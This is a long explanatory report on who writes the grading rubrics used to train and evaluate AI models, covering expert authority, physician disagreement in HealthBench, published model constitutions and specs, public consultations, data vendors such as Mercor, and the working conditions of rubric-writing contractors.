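Experts who write criteria mostly provide evidence too. A developer asks a physician about a dose because the physician knows more about doses, and Coyne recommends relying on labelers' knowledge for such questions. On this view, a developer who rejects a sound medical criterion for no medical reason acts irrationally, but the physician has no right to overrule the developer. To have authority in Coyne's sense, a group of labelers would have to be representative of the public, and the developer would have to agree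 to be bound by its decisions. Physicians whom a vendor picks for their qualifications meet neither condition.

Coyne also warns that developers can give a misleading account of who controls grading. A company can truthfully announce that physicians wrote its grading criteria when its own staff chose the cases, the judge and the scoring rule. Responsibility for a bad answer then seems to have shifted to the physicians, even though the company still made most of the decisions.

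### Do criteria give professionals more say?

Experts who write grading criteria arguably decide what counts as a good answer. InstructGPT's contractors had general instructions to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". As Coyne points out, a contractor could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of those words. A lawyer who writes a criterion specifies the meaning, and the grader receives it in the lawyer's own words.

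Other people can also read a criterion and object to it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents rubrics that OpenAI built from criteria written and rated by members of the public. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The rubric has four equally weighted criteria, one of which requires the answer to encourage the parent to express unconditional love. One version of GPT-5 met all four criteria and another met two. Someone who thinks the criterion about unconditional love imposes a particular culture's norms can delete it and recalculate. The first version's score stays at 1.00 and the second's rises from 0.50 to 0.67, so the first still scores higher.

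The opposing argument is that authority has become more concentrated, in the developer and in the few people who write the rubrics. The total number of people involved has not obviously fallen, since HealthBench and PRBench each had several times as many rubric writers as InstructGPT had labelers. But fewer people probably decide any one question. A reward model dilutes one labeler's strange opinion, whereas each PRBench rubric comes from one writer and one reviewer, and each writer produced about 106 criteria on average.

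The argument about the developer is stronger. Only people who have a rubric can inspect it, and most public rubrics come from benchmarks, which are made to be published. Most training rubrics are private. The experts who write them often don't know which developer is the client, so they can't find out whether anyone changed the weights they assigned or used their criteria at all. Professionals have gained some worthwhile say over the content of rubrics, but none over the rest of the process.

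### The last word on a university chatbot

Szymanski and colleagues observed much of the process in their ethnographic study of a university team building a chatbot for instructors. The developers drafted the criteria, and the teaching experts made only minor edits in the workshops.

The team first asked the experts to grade the chatbot's replies, so it could compare their ratings with the LLM judge's. This soon proved too tedious, because an expert had to read a whole conversation, work out which criteria applied, and give a rating and a justification. The developers took over the grading because they thought the workshops had given them a fair sense of how the experts would apply the criteria. They tried different instructions for the judge until its rankings came closer to the experts' assessments and their own. They met regularly to discuss which criteria mattered, and used the pattern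 of scores to decide what to fix in the chatbot.

For the training data, eighteen experts wrote the consultant's side of more than 130 conversations with a simulated instructor. These were too few to train on, so the developers generated synthetic dialogues modeled on them and expanded the set to 1,000. The developers had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, so they checked only the trained model's output.

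Decisions passed to the developers one at a time, each for a sensible reason, because the experts were busy and the developers were there every day. No one tried to exclude the experts. The developers said that human involvement was the part to trust and paid the experts by the hour, and a scholar from the university's teaching center set the project's requirements.

The study covered one team of three developers, with no vendor involved. A large laboratory can buy far more expert time, which might keep experts in the process for longer, but it also has more layers between the expert and the model. The experts trusted the project because colleagues at their university ran it, and they said they would be less comfortable giving their expertise to a commercial one.

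### What happens to disagreement

Suppose ten lawyers compare the two lease memos and seven prefer the one without the invented case. If a reward model learns from all ten labels, the gap between the two rewards that best fits them is

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

With nine lawyers out of ten on the same side, the gap would be about 2.20. The minority loses either way, but the size of the gap shows how divided the lawyers were. If one of the ten writes a rubric instead, the score reflects that lawyer's opinion and doesn't show that three colleagues would have disagreed.

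How much experts disagree therefore matters, and HealthBench provides unusually good data on part of the question. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. At least two physicians, and almost always exactly two, judged each pair of answer and criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

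Borgohain and Mariathas then divide the variance in the verdicts by source:

| Source of variance in the verdicts | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician was applying | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Replacing one physician with another would hardly change the average score, though it could easily change the verdict on a particular answer.

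The physicians disagreed a great deal, but the 81.8% figure overstates how much. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as the part of the physicians' judgment that varies unpredictably from case to case. However, it is a share of the variance in verdicts, and verdicts also vary because some answers meet a criterion and others don't, even when physicians agree. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which they disagree. They disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. So about 60% of the variance comes from physicians differing over the same answer, and most of the remaining 40% comes from real differences between criteria and between answers.

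Some disagreement between graders may be avoidable. When HealthBench's physicians had marked a conversation as missing context or ambiguously worded, graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. It seems physicians can agree that an answer handles a hard medical question properly, but they fill in missing facts differently. This explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. People who write criteria also fill in missing facts. If the lease question doesn't say which state the tenant is in, the writer may assume New York without noticing and give the rubric a deadline that is wrong in Texas.

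These physicians were applying 34 existing criteria. Disagreement might well be greater if they had to decide what an answer should contain. ClinConsensus gives an indirect hint of this. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and had a separate group of physicians grade the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The models tested on the benchmark met between 39.6% and 52.1%, even with GPT-5.1, the stricter judge, grading them.

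The result shows that the standard in a physician-written rubric can differ greatly from how other physicians answer the same question. It does not show that the physicians were worse at medicine than the models. Someone writing a rubric lists everything that a complete answer might contain, while a working physician may write only what the patient or colleague needs to know next. Some of the criteria also concern general matters such as disclaimers, which models readily supply.

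### Weights without reasons

The weights an author assigns to criteria are harder to check than the facts in them. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale for why one element is prioritized over another". They add that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the hierarchy of medical evidence, in which a clinical guideline or a review of many trials counts for more than a single observational study. A reader therefore can't tell whether a high-scoring answer is the one the best evidence supports or the one a particular physician preferred.

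The objection is fair, and it applies outside medicine. The lease rubric includes no reason why an invented case loses 8 points when the right deadline earns 10. Chen and colleagues, who work at a Beijing hospital and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, are promoting their own benchmark, but anyone can check whether a rubric includes reasons for its weights.

In their alternative, software derives the criteria from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's lung cancer guideline and the studies behind it, with a citation for each criterion. The software sorts the requirements into "must-have", "should-have" and "nice-to-have", and ranks errors by how much harm they could do. An answer with a critical safety error scores zero, whatever else it gets right.

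This solves about half of the problem. A citation can show that a drug is dangerous for a certain patient, but not how many follow-up instructions an answer must get right to make up for a second-best treatment. GAPS's designers still had to choose the tiers and what each is worth. The guideline also doesn't cover every case. The evidence only partly covers seven of the 92 published questions, and the paper's example is how to manage a lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy, for which no guideline gives direct advice. Linking criteria to evidence moves authority from one physician to a guideline committee and the benchmark's designers. For cancer treatment that is probably an improvement, since the committee has at least published its reasoning.

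### Constitutions and model specifications

Developers also set some standards without a vendor, in long documents about how their models should behave on every subject. These documents cover matters such as how to discuss abortion, where a license to practice law or medicine doesn't give anyone special authority.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), has Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and also lists Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Azar (2026) reports for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. A news report, *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*,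 quotes Anthropic's description of it as "the final authority" on Claude's behavior.

Anthropic did consult outsiders. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, counted fifteen external reviewers in the acknowledgements. But Anthropic thanks them there in general terms, without saying what any of them changed. The public saw the document later than the reviewers did. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. Anthropic officially published the document the following January.

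A published standard can still be hard to use. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thinks the constitution is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that people could follow. The constitution is long, at more than 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). But anyone who disagrees with a passage can quote it, which outsiders can't do with a private training rubric.

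Written principles also leave part of the decision to the model that applies them. Coyne argues that in Anthropic's original constitutional method, the designers choose principles that reflect their preferences, but the model decides whether an answer breaks one based on how it learned to interpret the words from its training text. The LLM judge interprets a lawyer's criterion in the same way.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company attributes the changes to experience with users, new capabilities and public feedback. In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it wanted much broader public input and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

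### Asking the public

*What are human values* (2024) describes an earlier, smaller trial of this approach with a representative sample of 500 Americans, who considered three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. The researchers used participants' judgments about which values were wiser to build a "moral graph". About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not ranked highest. The values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming those people as experts beforehand. The trial suggests that people will accept a process like this, although a developer would still have to choose to adopt the result.

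In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts, explained their choices, rated some ready-made criteria and could write their own. The company had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which the participants did not review. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

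The 80% agreement is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec. The ranking model had already trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with a model and partly by having a researcher read the responses. Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some changes, put off others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

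The public influenced the Spec, which is more than most consultations achieve. In Coyne's terms, though, the participants supplied evidence about people's preferences but had no authority, because OpenAI chose the prompts beforehand and could decline any proposal.

Hitzig and colleagues used the same group's criteria for CoVal, and their work shows how much depends on whoever combines the public's answers. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and it leaves out both of these.

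The full version has a subtler bias. Each criterion's contribution to the score depends on its average rating and on the number of people *n* who rated it:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{average rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 contributes 10 points, while a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 5 contributes only 5 points. The participant's criterion couldn't gain more support because nobody else saw it.

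Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter rubrics often reflect the dominant views in the group. They also find that shortening the rubrics barely affects accuracy. On new responses, the full rubrics ordered 75% of response pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the short ones 76%. But the combined ranking averages everyone's rankings, which hides minority views before the comparison begins.

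## How do data vendors find and vet experts?

AI developers often leave it to data vendors to find experts, such as the lawyer who writes the lease rubric, and to decide whether they are qualified. Several of these vendors have become very large businesses in a few years.

### The vendors

Mercor started in 2023 by matching Indian programmers with American startups over WhatsApp. In November 2026, its co-founder Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation thirteen months earlier. The company itself received less than $750 million because part of the money bought shares from employees. Mercor hasn't said how large that part was, as Riley (2026) points out in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

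Figures for these private companies are incomplete. Contrary Research, run by a venture capital firm, has compiled many of them. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* draws on Mercor's financial documents, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, covers Surge AI. Two Chinese outlets supply some missing figures. 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) covers Scale AI, and 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) covers Handshake, a college recruiting site that moved into AI data in 2025.

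| Vendor | Latest known valuation | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Up to $30 billion, in talks in 2025 | $1.4 billion in 2025 | Moreau |
| Scale AI | $29 billion, June 2025 | About $870 million in 2024 | 新浪财经, Contrary Research |
| Mercor | $20 billion, November 2026 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Foody, The Information |
| Handshake | $3.5 billion, January 2022 | About $1 billion a year from AI work, August 2026 | Contrary Research, 虎嗅网 |
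| Turing | $2.2 billion, March 2025 | About $300 million a year | Contrary Research |
| Micro1 | $500 million, September 2025 | $100 million a year, December 2025 | Contrary Research |

Snorkel AI, which supplied most of the lawyers for JudgmentBench, raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Investors also valued a Chinese counterpart of Surge at $1 billion when it had only $30 million in orders (Osawa, *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*).

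Revenue overstates these companies' size because it includes the money they pass on to experts. Handshake pays out 60% to 70% of its AI revenue and keeps roughly $300 million. Mercor pays out about two-thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

The headcounts need even more care. Foody writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, or $82 each for half a year, which is less than an hour's pay at Mercor's average rate. Nearly all of the five million must be people who have signed up and are waiting for work. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports a more useful number from Mercor, which said it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Estimates for Surge differ in the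 same way. Contrary Research reports about a million annotators, while Sacra's *Surge AI* counts about 50,000 expert contractors.

The vendors compete for a small number of buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Surge signed two of the same companies, OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2022, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*.

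Losing one of these buyers is serious for a vendor. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, stopped working with Scale. In Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had already been winding the work down and looking for more specialized data elsewhere. Scale has since turned toward businesses and government, and in December 2026 it laid off dozens of people from the team that serves AI laboratories, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*. Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so the break may have been less complete than it seemed. Meta also suspended work with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026. Dina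 (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, says Mercor lost the account because of the breach.

### One lawyer's application

Suppose the author of the lease rubric applied through Mercor, whose process Contrary Research describes in the most detail.

The lawyer creates a profile and looks through the listings, which can be filtered by pay and fit. (Handshake, which says 30 million people already use its network, can skip some of this.) At this point the vendor knows only that the lawyer is interested and has some spare time.

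The lawyer then has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which has the lawyer's résumé, asks about particular skills and follows up on the answers. Angelo reports that Mercor's staff then review the interview. The number of interviews helps explain why Mercor automated this step. By February 2025 it had held more than 100,000, which at 20 minutes each would take one interviewer about 16 years of full-time work.

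An interview, unlike a résumé, can test whether a lawyer can explain a judgment aloud, which is one of the abilities a criteria author needs. But conversation also hides vagueness, the typical weakness of a bad criterion. If the lawyer says that a memo should "deal properly with the deadline", the interviewer can ask what "properly" means and get a good answer. An LLM judge applying a rubric with the same wording can't get that clarification from the lawyer.

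Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. This is fair to a good lawyer who freezes on camera, but it also makes the test easier to pass by luck. If a borderline applicant has a 30% chance of passing on any one attempt, and a single pass is enough, four attempts raise the chance to

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76$$

The real figure could be higher or lower, since people get better with practice and an interviewer may keep spotting the same gap.

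For some roles, Mercor adds a written exercise in which applicants use a rubric to analyze a prompt and a model's response. The assessment for its audio evaluator role also has them draft their own criteria, which is by far the best evidence of whether they can write good ones. A reviewer can see at once whether a lawyer, for example, has written two criteria that overlap or packed three requirements into one, but not how the criteria would work on new answers. A vendor could test this by using each applicant's draft rubric to grade answers that experienced lawyers had already ranked. The test would be affordable for rubric projects, which can be small. About 100 experts produced the first version of APEX, Mercor's benchmark of professional work, which had 200 tasks with an average of 29 criteria each.

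If Mercor selects the lawyer, he or she must complete an onboarding checklist. One outside company verifies the lawyer's identity and another runs a background check. The lawyer signs the terms of work and an agreement that covers confidentiality and gives up rights in whatever he or she writes, then fills in a tax form and sets up payment. The lawyer can log hours only after completing these steps, so the interview and the exercise appear to be unpaid. The checks help establish who the lawyer is, but they don't test whether he or she can write a criterion.

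Mercor reuses a passed assessment for other roles that it considers compatible. A physician who has passed an evaluation of diagnostic reasoning, for example, doesn't have to requalify for each new project. This saves time, but a physician can be excellent at diagnosis without knowing how to write a rubric for it. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, a Bloomberg column, compares rubric writing to designing the bar exam. A law license shows that its holder passed the exam, which doesn't establish that they could design one.

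### What sets the pay

When Angelo looked at Mercor's listings in January 2026, hourly rates ran from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and the company advertised an average of $86. Contrary Research says some specialists earn up to $200. Surge recruits through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation, which advertised a starting wage of $20 in mid-2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast. The $1,000 in the Bloomberg column's headline is far above these rates and is a poor guide to what an ordinary applicant could expect.

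Since Mercor keeps about a third of its revenue, a client pays around $130 for an hour that earns the expert $86.

Part of the spread in pay reflects what people could earn elsewhere. A private equity analyst won't give up an evening for $10, while many people speak two languages, and some of them live where $10 is a decent wage. Demand matters as well as scarcity. A specialist in medieval land charters is harder to find than an investment banker, but no laboratory is likely to order hundreds of rubrics about land charters. Foody says laboratories want models that do "economically valuable work", and the first version of APEX accordingly covered investment banking, consulting, law and medicine.

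Demand also depends on what models still get wrong. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, gives the example of petroleum engineering. Programmers have left an enormous public record of their work online, and a computer can check much of it. Petroleum engineers, by contrast, combine well data, old files and specialist software, and hardly any of that is on the internet. Handshake therefore has to find people who have done the job, reconstruct the files and tools they used, and have them set tasks with grading standards. Lord concedes that teaching a model a skill reduces future demand for teaching it, but he expects each new generation of models to need harder tasks. Handshake sells those tasks, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast. Alibaba's team dropped some physicians' cases from ClinConsensus because existing models did too well on them, which is an independent sign that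 buyers pay for difficulty.

None of these forces directly rewards writing good criteria. The listing sets a rate for the field before anyone has seen the applicant's writing, so a careful lawyer and a careless one may start at the same pay.

### Who is missing

Mercor's contractors have no fixed hours. Some work ten hours a week and others forty or more, on projects that last weeks or months. *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), a Bloomberg Law report on the company's recruits, describes Melania Poonacha, a pediatric hospitalist in San Francisco who works about ten hours a week for Mercor.

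Mercor's pay figures suggest that she is more typical than the people who work full time. The company said in January 2026 that it paid experts about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that pays for about 2,900 eight-hour days of work, far too few for 30,000 people to be working full time.

This arrangement suits people with free time during the week, but not a litigator in the middle of a trial. Some professionals would also need their employer's permission. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody acknowledges that some companies fear losing their customers to AI developers, and says that Mercor tries to stop contractors from handing over their employers' secrets. A cautious in-house lawyer might well decide that the side income isn't worth the risk.

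People who have lost their jobs have more time for this work and need the money more. Angelo links the growth of this work to an unsettled market for professional jobs, but vendors don't seem to publish what share of their experts are out of work. Unemployed experts don't necessarily write worse criteria, since a lawyer whose firm closed last month knows as much about leases as before. But a lawyer who left practice six years ago may put a notice period in the rubric that the legislature has since changed, and a résumé check that covers only the law degree wouldn't catch the error.

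Career stage probably matters too. Handshake's network grew out of college recruiting, and $150 an hour is a good rate for a young associate but well below what a partner at a large firm bills, so vendors are likely to get fewer senior people. In JudgmentBench, the most senior lawyers ranked the answers differently from the most junior ones. A more junior pool could therefore produce a somewhat different standard, though not necessarily a worse one.

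Sources disagree about where Mercor's experts live. Mercor told Angelo that 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 were in the United States. Contrary Research names India as Mercor's largest source of talent, with the United States second and more than 45 countries in all. Both could be right if "talent" includes applicants who never got work. Mercor would then have turned away a much larger share of Indians than of Americans. AI Engineer's *Surge AI* says that Surge covers more than 70 languages, while Contrary Research describes Handshake's selling point as educated workers fluent in English. A mostly American pool can skew criteria in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, an American physician may require an answer to recommend a drug that is unavailable in Kenya, or to mention insurance to a patient whose care is free.

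Developers can reach experts by other routes. Eleven of the JudgmentBench lawyers came through their firms' pro bono programs, so they were in current practice and a colleague could vouch for them. The teaching experts who helped with the university chatbot were wary of commercial projects, so a vendor's advertisement would presumably not have persuaded them. A professional body can also contribute without providing experts. GAPS, for example, took its criteria from a cancer network's published guideline. These routes are slower, and none of them could easily supply thousands of people in a month.

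Meta has tried using its own staff, whose abilities it knew far better than a vendor learns in 20 minutes. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes skilled engineers who were furious that the company had drafted them into labeling data.

### False credentials, and real ones

Outsiders can't easily tell how often applicants lie about their qualifications. Vendors describe their checks but don't seem to publish how many false résumés they catch, and that count would miss the applicants who got through. An identity check ties an account to a real person. If the vendor compares the photograph with the interview video, the check can also reveal that a better-qualified friend took the interview for the applicant. It helps less against an applicant who reads out a chatbot's answers, or who passes honestly and then hands the account to somebody else.

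Even genuine credentials may not predict who will write good criteria. Training in the field matters a lot, as the dietitians' criteria showed, but differences in credentials among qualified people may matter less. HealthBench's physicians differed little in overall strictness, so paying extra for a more distinguished one might change the grading very little. But those physicians were applying criteria, and writing them could depend much more on the individual.

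The InstructGPT researchers mostly avoided the problem by testing applicants on the labeling itself. Vendors could likewise test applicants on writing criteria. They already have much of the data they would need to learn which credentials predict good criteria. They keep each expert's degree, years in practice and interview on file, and could compare these with how often reviewers send back that expert's criteria.

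A vendor that published this analysis would still have to interpret it carefully, because it sees work only from the people it hired. Suppose Mercor accepts lawyers with weak résumés only when they do very well on the written exercise. The hired lawyers with weak résumés may then write criteria as good as everyone else's, which would make résumés look useless even if they predict quality fairly well among all applicants. To avoid this, a vendor could give a small paid trial to a random sample of applicants, including some it would normally reject, and have reviewers grade their criteria without knowing who wrote them.

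## Under what conditions do criteria authors work?

After a vendor approves a lawyer and the lawyer signs the contract, work can begin within the hour and stop the same week. Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine describes this work in detail, drawing on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data for Mercor and its competitors. Most of them used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Some wrote rubrics, while others checked rubrics or wrote reference answers.

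Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The people Dzieza interviewed are not a random sample of them, and people with grievances have more reason to talk to a reporter. Their accounts are good evidence that certain practices exist, but much weaker evidence of how common those practices are.

### Code names and sudden endings

Projects have code names, and managers refer to the AI developer only as "the client". Workers who find out which company it is are not allowed to tell anyone, even colleagues on the same project. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking these agreements that they replace even the code names in online forums, for example by calling a project named Raven "Poe".

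Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that confidentiality keeps pay down because workers can't demand what they are worth without proof of their past work. A lawyer who has written a hundred excellent rubrics can't show any of them to the next vendor. Confidentiality probably also makes the rubrics harder to write. A lawyer unsure how heavily to penalize a missed deadline would normally ask a colleague, but can't show the colleague the criterion or explain what it is for.

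Katya, the former content marketer, enjoyed her first rubric project, and the pay was good. Mercor paused it two days after she started and canceled it a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment. The next offer came by email at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. Managers on that project announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. A third project was nearly the same as the first, except that she also had to find prompts the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank.

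The screenwriter Ruth Fowler had a similar experience. In a passage quoted by Longreads, she says she was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. In her essay, *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), she recalls a team leader's midnight message telling her to expect nothing from the work and to think of it as a "second job".

### Working against the clock

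Mercor tracks working time with Insightful, a program that people install on their own computers and that records their activity to the second. Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and the program prompts anyone who hasn't typed for a few minutes to say whether they have been working. This suits data entry better than rubric writing, because a lawyer who spends ten minutes reading a statute, or deciding whether an omission deserves 4 points or 8, types very little.

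Each task also has a target time. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality show, saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target on a difficult task and hoped it would be okay, and the next day they were gone. He started turning Insightful off while he read the instructions, and worked for free whenever he ran over. Unpaid hours like these make tasks look shorter in the vendor's records than they are, so a manager who relies on those records could easily conclude that the target is generous.

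Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI, which every vendor forbids. They are selling human expertise, and their employees told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep out machine-written work.

Other vendors also remove people abruptly. Workers on Surge's platform call an empty task list "the dash of death", because it often means the company has dismissed them without telling them. Five contractors on OpenAI projects told Business Insider that Handshake had suspended their accounts without warning over the winter of 2025–26, and four had not been paid for their work, according to Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*. Handshake's reasons included working from places the contract didn't allow and taking longer on tasks than its internal benchmarks, according to *Locked Out of Work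 and Left Unpaid*, a summary by McCormack Law Firm, which represents workers. Some contractors had already worked dozens of hours. At least one disputed the reasons and said nobody had raised a problem during the work.

### Why the terms keep changing

People across the industry gave Dzieza much the same explanation. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a vendor for chemistry data. The vendor recruits chemists, who produce a batch, and then everyone waits while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then want something slightly different, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's cost estimate is wrong, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to hurry.

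Rough arithmetic shows how strong this pressure can be. At Mercor's average rates, a client pays around $130 for an hour of work, and the expert gets $86 of it. If Mercor quotes a price for a five-hour rubric, the client pays $650, the expert gets $430 and Mercor keeps $220. If the client's new instructions turn it into a seven-hour rubric at the same price, the expert should get $602, which leaves Mercor $48. Mercor can get its $220 back at the expert's expense, either by lowering the rate to about $61 an hour or by insisting that the task still takes five hours.

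A senior employee of one large vendor said that developers keep vendors in the dark, "so we inevitably keep the contributors in the dark". Vendors also have little reason to hire fewer people, because idle contractors cost them nothing and with a large pool of them, someone will take a task at any hour.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is project-based contracting that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The company told Fowler that it tries to give as much notice as possible and that contractors "choose when and how much to work". Hagberg's description is accurate, and it confirms the workers' main complaint, that the work is insecure. The claim about choice is harder to accept, because workers who ignore a 7 p.m. announcement may find no tasks left in the morning.

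### People who like the work

The work suits some people very well. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month from it, and a chemist who had also found paid work demonstrating poker and singing. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times account of the trade, describes the work in its summary as both "a bonanza" and "bleak".

Both descriptions can be true because people depend on the money to different degrees. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists full-time workers with an extra job in the evenings, as well as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find a job. If a project stops for five weeks, the hospitalist in San Francisco who works ten hours a week for Mercor loses some extra income. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, waited out a similar five-week stop without knowing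 when she would be paid again.

Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told The Wall Street Journal that she joked with friends about training AI to take her job, Futurism reports. Something close to this happened to a linguist whom Dzieza interviewed. For a year he wrote three or four rubrics a week, always for questions the models couldn't answer. By late 2025 the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, so he was lucky to finish one a week. The project ended, and he was still out of work five months later.

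### The retail expert and the chatbots

One of Dzieza's cases connects working conditions directly to the data. A retail expert had to invent requests for inventory-management dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked them how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the prompt sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

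Someone on $50 an hour who still needs eight hours for a task, but reports only the target of three and a half, earns $175, or about $22 an hour. Using a chatbot to finish in three and a half hours brings the rate back to $50. Each cut in the target therefore increases the pay people lose by obeying the ban on chatbots.

This is one worker's account of a prompt. Dzieza does not report that the worker used a chatbot to write criteria, that a reviewer noticed anything, or that the finished task was bad. The chatbot may well have suggested a good trap, but the client was paying to learn where models fail at retail work, and a chatbot's guess about what it would fail at could be quite different from what a store manager needs.

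The evidence about prompts probably applies to criteria too, because on Katya's projects the same people wrote both under the same deadlines. A lawyer short on time could ask a chatbot for twenty criteria about ending a lease and get a respectable list in a minute. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of them, but the criterion most likely to be missing is one based on experience with such leases, such as knowing that this kind of landlord often disputes whether the notice arrived.

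Shorter deadlines can also make criteria worse when nobody cheats. A lawyer may rely on memory for the notice period instead of looking it up, or write "explains the tenant's obligations" because breaking it into five atomic criteria would take another hour. A vendor adds to the problem if it drops everyone who runs over on a hard task, because the people it keeps will include those who finish quickly by not checking their work as well as those who are skilled.

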